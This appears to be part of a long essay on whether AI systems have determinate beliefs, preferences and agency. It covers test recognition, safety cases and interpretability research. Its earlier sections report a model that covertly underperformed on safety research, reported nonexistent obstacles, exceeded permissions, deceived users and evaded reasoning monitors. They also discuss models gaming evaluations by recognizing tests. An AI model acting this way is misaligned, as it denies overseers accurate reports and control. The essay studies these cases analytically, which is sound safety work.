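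Li and colleagues' AUROC of 0.89 measures how well a model can tell tests from real conversations when asked, not how often it games tests. They treated this ability as an upper limit on what models do unprompted, and they assumed that the models answered honestly. The real conversations came from public collections that may not resemble any company's traffic. The style of the model that wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and every model that judged Claude's transcripts rated them as more like real use.

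The effect on a developer's estimates could still be large. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of the runs it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognizes 90% of tests, 10,000 test runs will produce about 10 harmful ones instead of 100. Running another million tests would only make the developer more certain of a figure that is ten times too low. Recognition can also make the estimate too high, because a model may misbehave in runs it classifies as simulations without real consequences.

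Experimenters can reduce this problem if they have access to the inside of the model. They can suppress its representation of being tested and repeat the tests to get a better idea of how it behaves when it takes a situation to be real, provided they haven't disturbed anything else. Ordinary tests are still useful, particularly when the results are bad. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its permissions and deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor did, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

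### Trust that turns out to be misplaced

An observer's expectations are the easiest of the disputed facts to obtain before a system runs. She can determine whether she endorses the system's choices, in Demski's sense, by examining her own opinions, without seeing its weights or any test results. But her opinions can be wrong, and agency of this kind diminishes as she learns more about the system.

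OpenAI's researchers found an example when they used GPT-6 Astra for safety and alignment work, and thezvi quotes their account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behavior as misaligned. A colleague who believed there was an obstacle because Astra reported one was endorsing Astra's belief.

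The researchers then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in whether they were presented as safety research or capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the capabilities versions. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model finds such tasks dubious and doesn't want to refuse openly. The model's reports would be unreliable under either explanation.

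The colleague's trust in Astra could have satisfied a subjective definition before the first run. To find out whether she *should* rely on Astra, somebody had to gather evidence about its performance by comparing its results on matched tasks. *Local Trust* would let her withhold trust from the model in safety research alone, but she would have to know to exclude that domain.

### Safety cases before training continues

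Companies now face demands for evidence in advance, whichever definition they prefer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power have long used such arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea from deployment to training. The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to foresee.

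The guidelines ask developers to review training data for tasks that reward cheating, and to isolate and monitor the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognize tests and set thresholds that block further work. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a dissenting report in which another staff member looks for gaps in the argument, and each of several senior leaders can then veto the run.

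OpenAI specifies when evidence of safety must be ready but not what kind of facts it must cover. A team could argue that a run is safe because the model can't reach the internet, without deciding whether the model is an agent or what preferences it has. OpenAI relies on containment during training because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

Training also complicates the idea of a fact fixed in advance. When a team asks to continue a training run, the current weights, the data and the update procedure are fixed, but the final weights do not exist yet. A strictly structural argument would therefore have to predict what the procedure will produce, as Hubinger and colleagues' model of selection tries to do. Test results from an earlier version are already known, but they describe a system that further training will replace.

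The outside reviewers OpenAI engaged in November 2026 will also combine different kinds of evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi lists four claims that Apollo Research will assess about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions.

| Claim | Kind of fact | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | training history | the model learned it without a reward |
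| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | outcomes of tests | the model recognized the tests |
| Models have not attempted it in internal use | outcomes of real runs | nobody noticed an attempt |
| People could detect the reasoning behind it | hypothetical runs | the model doesn't write its reasoning out |

Another reviewer, Goodfire, will analyze the models' internals. The four claims support one another because they fail for different reasons, but a model good at concealment could make the last three fail together.

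thezvi doubts that OpenAI's full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also like the company to record an incident as soon as a model forms an intention to misbehave, even if it then abandons the attempt for strategic reasons. Such a rule would require evidence of a goal where there is no harmful outcome to count, so OpenAI would have to infer the intention from the model's reasoning or its activations.

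In December 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that every company demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass agreed limits on capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity can determine when a company must demonstrate its safeguards, but it doesn't measure the model's goals. The criteria proposed for the first limit focus on whether people can monitor the model, so a company could meet them without knowing the model's goals before a run if it could detect them during the run. This may be getting harder, since thezvi notes that in some of OpenAI's tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

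## Whether a system has one determinate set of beliefs and preferences

Even if a developer knew everything about a system, including how it would act in every possible run, several different sets of beliefs and preferences might still fit what she knew. Structural definitions rest on the assumption that facts about the system determine which set is correct. Subjective definitions contradict this assumption or do without it, because they depend only on which description is useful to an observer. The difference matters in practice because an assistant that serves the wrong preference can do harm while believing that it helps.

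Philosophers faced this problem before AI researchers did. In 1974 David Lewis imagined working out from scratch what a man called Karl believes, desires and means. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) quotes Lewis's statement of the task: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." Donald Davidson, who had named this project "radical interpretation" a year earlier, in effect allowed the interpreter only Karl's behavior. An interpreter could fail at Davidson's version and still succeed at Lewis's, which also allows her other physical facts about Karl.

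### Why behavior does not fix preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behavior alone isn't enough. They had in mind an AI system that watches people, infers what they want, and then helps them get it. Because people make systematic mistakes, the system has to infer two things at once. One is a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation. The other is a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits the person's policy $\pi$ if

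$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to $\pi$. One example is the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function.

The robot mouse follows a light that marks the cheese correctly 90% of the time. At least five pairs fit its policy.

| What the mouse wants | Score for following the light | Score for going against it | How the mouse chooses |
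|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.9 | 0.1 | highest score |
| To avoid cheese | −0.9 | −0.1 | lowest score |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | follows the light whatever the scores |
| To follow the light | 1 | 0 | highest score |
| Not to follow the light | −1 | 0 | lowest score |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the last three degenerate, because all their information comes from the policy. The pair in which the mouse wants nothing is a fair description of program A, the two-line program that follows the light by a fixed rule.

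Researchers already knew that behavior doesn't fully determine a reward function, but the known gaps were less serious. Adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Two reward functions may also recommend the same actions in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in enough other environments. Watching in more environments doesn't settle what program B wants, however. B, which computes its turns, goes against the light once the engineer has rewired the light and updated B's map, so B can't simply want to follow the light. But a mouse that hates cheese and always takes the worst option would do the same, and an observer can still say that B wants to do whatever its policy prescribes.

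An assistant that doesn't know which pair is right can't guarantee a good outcome by being cautious either. Suppose it must decide whether to bring the mouse some cheese, which is worth either 1 or −1 to the mouse. Whether or not it brings the cheese, it may fall 1 point short of the best it could have done. If it tosses a coin, it falls short by half a point on average, whichever value is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a general result that, for any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible one.

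### Whether simplicity helps

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity $K$ of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. They define the negative of a planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, which gives

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

So if a pair fits, the pair with the opposite reward function and the opposite planner fits too. Reversing both adds only a few symbols, so the two pairs' complexities differ by at most a small constant in any reasonable programming language. For example, to rewrite Program B as a mouse that hates cheese and picks the option it values less, a programmer changes the value of cheese from 1 to −1 and "take the larger" to "take the smaller".

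A난 advantage of a few bits reflects the choice of programming language rather than anything about the mouse. If the observer gives a description of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, and the reversed program is 8 bits longer, she considers it 256 times less probable. But in a language that has a built-in command for finding the smallest number and has to construct the one for finding the largest, the mouse that hates cheese could have the shorter program. Whatever the initial odds, no observation will change them.

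The degenerate pairs are also close to the minimum length. From any pair that fits, a short program can compute the policy and use it to build a degenerate pair, such as one in which the mouse wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much longer. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of those people has to specify how far each price departs from what the goods are really worth to them, and the policy doesn't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann also support the conjecture by noting that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without agreeing on one.

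Critics have objected that the same reasoning would undermine physics. A physical theory combines laws with initial conditions, and one could write the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and leave the laws empty, yet nobody concludes that physicists shouldn't use simplicity. The critics add that a pair can contain more information than the policy without being longer to describe. If people work out their actions from goals, the shortest program that reproduces their behavior may contain those goals. In a hockey match, for example, an observer who has separated the players' aims from their skills can predict, without needing a longer description, that they will attack the other goal after changing ends.

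These are good objections to the conjecture, but they don't affect the reversed pair. A team that hated scoring and always did its worst would also attack the other goal. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares two physical theories that agree on every possible observation and points out that which one we use for predictions makes no practical difference. Likewise, someone who only wants to predict the mouse can ignore the reversed pair, but the assistant with the cheese can't, because the two pairs call for opposite actions.

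Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions (assumptions about what agents are likely to want or what counts as nearly rational) and that she can't derive them from observation. People must already share some, since they often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes. One such assumption would be that shouting and a red face mean anger.

### What the program adds

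A developer who can read the code faces a problem closer to Lewis's than to Davidson's. In program B she finds the number 0.9, the number 1, and an instruction to take the turn with the larger result. No instruction takes the turn with the smaller result, but this doesn't rule out the mouse that does its worst, because the programmer chose the name "value" for the stored 1. Another inspector could rename it "harm", without changing any instruction, and describe B as working out which turn is more harmful and then taking it.

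She can settle the matter by defining a preference by its effects. If a preference for an outcome is a state that makes the system bring that outcome about, the stored 1 is a preference for cheese. Saying that the mouse hates cheese would then misuse the word "hates", because the state it describes has all the effects of a wish for cheese. The definition is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since no observation requires it, but it is a mild one because it only fixes the meaning of a word.

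Distinguishing B's belief from its preference requires a similar decision. B multiplies 0.9 by 1, and because the order doesn't matter, an inspector could read 0.9 as the value the mouse places on the marked corridor and 1 as its certainty of getting that value. People usually tell beliefs from preferences by noticing that evidence changes beliefs but leaves preferences much the same. B never changes either number, so only the engineer's habits distinguish them. She corrects the 0.9 when the light changes and leaves the 1 alone. If the mouse revised the 0.9 itself after each run, its program would show which number was the belief.

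The parts of a learned network aren't labelled, and a belief or preference may be spread across many weights that also do other work. Chalmers explains that identifying the active concepts isn't enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the network may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the whole proposition is known, it could be one the network has as a goal, believes, assigns a probability to, or only supposes for the sake of argument. He calls the work of telling these apart propositional interpretability, and proposes "thought logging", keeping a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes, as a long-term challenge for researchers.

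B is easy to interpret because its stored 1 has a single function, but a network may also lack this unity. One state might steer the network's plans toward an outcome while another makes it describe that outcome as bad. Defining preferences by what they do would then give no single answer about whether the network prefers the outcome, even to someone who understood every weight.

### Can a rock run program B?

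Hilary Putnam raised a more radical objection in 1988, which would affect even program B. He argued that any physical system carries out every computation of a certain kind, so structural definitions would apply to everything. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the argument and replies to it.

A finite-state automaton is a set of states with rules for which state follows which. A simple one alternates between A and B, and a rock can be described as doing the same. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so we can label its states in successive minutes $s_1$ to $s_7$. If we define state $a$ as "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" and state $b$ as "$s_2$ or $s_4$ or $s_6$", the rock goes through $abababa$, just as the automaton alternates between A and B. The same method works for any other automaton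 that takes no input.

Chalmers replies that running a program also requires the right behavior in circumstances that don't arise. Program B has a turn for each position of the light, even in a run where the light only shows left. Putnam's mapping covers only what actually happened to the rock. If the weather had changed at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that the mapping doesn't include.

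Chalmers then shows that Putnam could repair the argument by adding two parts to the rock: a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With these parts, the rock satisfies the stricter requirement for every automaton without input. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Automata with inputs are harder to find in a rock, but a system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every automaton that gives the same outputs. With these additions, a machine that always prints zero would also implement one that tests whether each number is prime and then prints zero whatever the result. By the same reasoning, a mouse running program A with a recorder and a dial attached would also be running program B.

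To avoid this result, Chalmers describes a computation by the states of many separate parts, each in its own physical region, and by rules for how each part depends on the others. A system implements the computation only if its parts can vary independently and affect one another according to those rules. To run B in this sense, the mouse needs one part for the light's reliability and another for the value of cheese. If the reliability changes to 0.2 and the value stays at 1, the turn must change. The mouse with the recorder has no such parts. Chalmers argues that very few physical systems have the structure that a complex computation of this kind requires.

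Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers with the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the sequence of states that a program would go through in one particular run. That might matter for a property that depends only on what actually happens, as some philosophers suspect consciousness does. It matters less for beliefs and preferences, because a developer attributes these to the mouse partly to predict what it would do if the light showed the other side, and she can't predict that from the record of a single run.

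Chalmers's reply means that structural definitions can refer to a fact about which computation a system carries out. It does not solve the naming problem, because B carries out the same computation whether we call its stored 1 "value" or "harm".

### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a standard account in which agency has four components. They argue, more broadly, that judging whether a system has any one of these components requires a choice that the system doesn't determine. They call these four choices a reference frame.

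To define an agent, one must draw a boundary between it and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a person's stick can count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. For a neural network that learns from reward, one could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and even the optimal policy can depend on this choice.

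An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. Kenton and colleagues propose a causal test meant to make this distinction exact, but the result depends on which variables the analyst includes in the model.

Identifying meaningful goals requires some further principle, because a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves as if it wanted 20 degrees, and a rock can be described as wanting to roll downhill. The last component, adaptivity, depends on what kind of change counts. Program A turns left or right depending on the light, so it is adaptive if a change of output is enough, but not if its rule must change.

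Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. The argument would not show that agency depends on the observer's opinions. A train passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and perhaps 100 kilometers an hour relative to the ground, but once somebody has specified the frame, nobody's beliefs affect the answer. Likewise, suppose two inspectors agree to draw the boundary around the mouse, to include its stored numbers in the causal model, to count only goals that the program stores and uses, and to treat any response to the light as adaptation. They must then agree that B qualifies and A doesn't, even if one of them knows more about cheese than the other. By contrast, two observers who accept Demski's definition could still disagree, because endorsement depends on their own probabilities.

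If the frame counts a goal as meaningful whenever attributing it helps somebody predict the system, then whether the system meets the goal component depends on what that person knows and can calculate. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose a frame. Choosing a frame this way means adopting a subjective definition, but the argument doesn't require that choice.

Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A developer who can retrain a network but not its users has a good reason to draw the boundary around the network. Someone investigating the agents that attacked Hugging Face has a reason to draw it around the whole group. Agency also differs from speed in that nobody has a rule for converting it from one frame to another, as physicists do for speed. A developer who finds that a network isn't an agent by itself therefore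 can't infer whether the network combined with its tools and saved notes is one.

### Positions on language models

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) distinguishes several views of what it would take for a language model to have a belief. The table adds List's view and one from sociology, and shows what each view implies when two interpretations fit a model's behavior equally well.

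| Position | What makes an attribution correct | If two interpretations fit the behavior equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | it makes good sense of the system | there may be no further fact |
| Dispositionalism | the system would act as a believer does | both may be correct in part |
| Representationalism | an internal state represents the proposition | the internal state may decide |
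| List's realism | the system really has the state, and good explanations are evidence of it | more evidence may decide |
| Relational view | people and machines together sustain it | the question may concern the wrong unit |

Ward adopts the intentional stance because it lets researchers describe systems precisely without settling whether they have minds. He treats two conditions for agency as essentially equivalent: that describing a system by its beliefs and goals is useful, and that the system adapts robustly in many environments to achieve coherent goals. Describing Program A this way is useful at its junction, but the program does not adapt, so a system can meet the first condition without the second. Ward notes that language models work in far more settings than a chess program does, but may change their behavior because of irrelevant features of a prompt. He finds the evidence about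 whether language models are persons surprisingly inconclusive.

Chalmers tries to avoid the dispute about minds in another way, by proposing "generalized propositional attitudes" that don't require a mind. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70, even if it believes and desires nothing in the ordinary sense. Researchers may need to invent new categories for AI systems, in which case it might not make sense to ask whether some of their states are beliefs or desires.

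List treats the existence of stable beliefs in AI systems as largely an empirical matter. He adds that a correct description of the algorithm doesn't make a description in terms of beliefs wrong, just as an account of someone's neurons doesn't refute the explanation that she raised her hand to vote. A state passes his test for controlling an action if the system wouldn't have acted that way without the state, and would act the same way with it in other similar circumstances. B's stored value passes at the junction, since B turns away from the light if the engineer makes the value negative. Experiments like this can show that a stable state guides a system's actions, but they can't distinguish between pairs of beliefs and preferences that predict the same result for every experiment. List's view therefore also needs an agreement about what "desire" means.

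Sociologists who regard agency as relational doubt that it belongs to individual systems. In Bruno Latour's example, a driver slows down for a speed bump near a school to protect his suspension, while the people who installed the bump wanted to protect the children. Latour attributes the slowing to the driver, car and bump together. On this view, the mouse's pursuit of cheese belongs to the mouse, the light and the engineer together, and a language model's preferences would shift with its users and tools. This describes the group of agents in the Hugging Face attack rather well, since their goal came from another agent. It is less useful to a developer deciding what to retrain, because she still needs facts about the model itself, namely how it would respond in each setting.

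### Evidence about beliefs

Representationalists would expect a probe that detects a model's beliefs to work across subjects and wordings, and they would expect changing the detected state to change what the model does. Early probes only partly worked. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on activations to separate true sentences from false ones, with an average accuracy between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes of this kind failed on sentences containing "not".

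Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by using no labels. They gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looked for a probe whose two outputs, $p^+$ and $p^-$, behaved like the probabilities of a statement and its negation. The probe minimizes

$$\big(p^+ + p^- - 1\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

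where the last term stops it from giving both answers a probability of one half. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly.

The formula's consistency requirement doesn't identify beliefs, just as simplicity doesn't identify preferences in Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs. Swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ gives an equally good result, so the method by itself doesn't show whether it has found truth or falsehood. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve a perfect score. When they added an irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed", to the end of each prompt, the method tended to detect which word was there instead of whether the answer was true.

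Later work gives more support to the idea that models represent truth. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) found that in several models two directions in the activations separate true from false statements. One tracks truth in general, and the other reverses when a sentence contains a negation, which explains why earlier probes failed. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) changed activations along a direction found by its probes, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Such experiments can settle which end of the direction means "true", because the two ends have opposite effects on the model's behavior.

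These statements were mostly short and uncontroversial, such as which country a city is in. The results make it likely that the models had stable internal states that track simple facts. An interpretationist can accept this and still deny that a model has one determinate belief on a question where its answers depend on the wording.

### Evidence about preferences

For preferences, researchers have relied more on choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes and asked language models which of two they would prefer, in both orders and many times over. They assumed that a model's utility for outcome $x$ varies randomly around a mean $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that

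$$\Pr(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If cheese had a mean of 1 and an empty corridor a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, a model would choose cheese 92% of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cyclical preferences, such as preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. In the largest, these made up less than 1% of cases. The utilities implied disturbing exchange rates, such as GPT-4o trading about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

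Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) disputed this kind of inference in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They found that the values models expressed changed considerably with the question format. When they returned to the comparison of lives and let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference, the apparent ranking of nationalities largely disappeared. Forcing a choice can make a slight tendency look like a firm exchange rate.

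Averaging over the order of the options can also conceal that a model is ignoring the outcomes. A model that always chose the first option would pick each outcome half the time, so the formula would represent it as indifferent between all 500 outcomes. To distinguish this from indifference, an experimenter has to look at the two orders separately.

The formula also builds in a planner, the assumption that the model usually chooses what it prefers and sometimes errs. If one reverses the sign of every mean and assumes that the model usually chooses what it likes less, the fit is exactly as good. So the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found shows that the models' choices had a stable order. It is evidence of preferences only if one already assumes that the models usually choose what they prefer. That assumption is reasonable, but a good fit can't confirm it.

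Comparing what models say with what they do is a more demanding test. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked models which topics they preferred, then let them move through a virtual environment and choose topics of conversation, with varying costs and rewards. The models' stated preferences reliably correlated with their choices, though the strength of the correlation varied by model and condition. But their answers to a well-being questionnaire were inconsistent when the experimenters changed the wording and kept the meaning.

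Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the numbers are weak evidence about current systems. The pattern is still evidence against any position on which a system's preferences are either all determinate or all indeterminate. A dispositionalist can attribute a preference about topics, where the model's words and choices agree, and withhold judgment about lives, where the answer depends on the format of the question. A representationalist would want to find the state behind the choice of topic and change it, to see whether the model's statements and choices change together. If only one of them changed, the model would have two states that could each be called its preference, on different grounds, and someone would have to decide which one the word "preference" should refer to.
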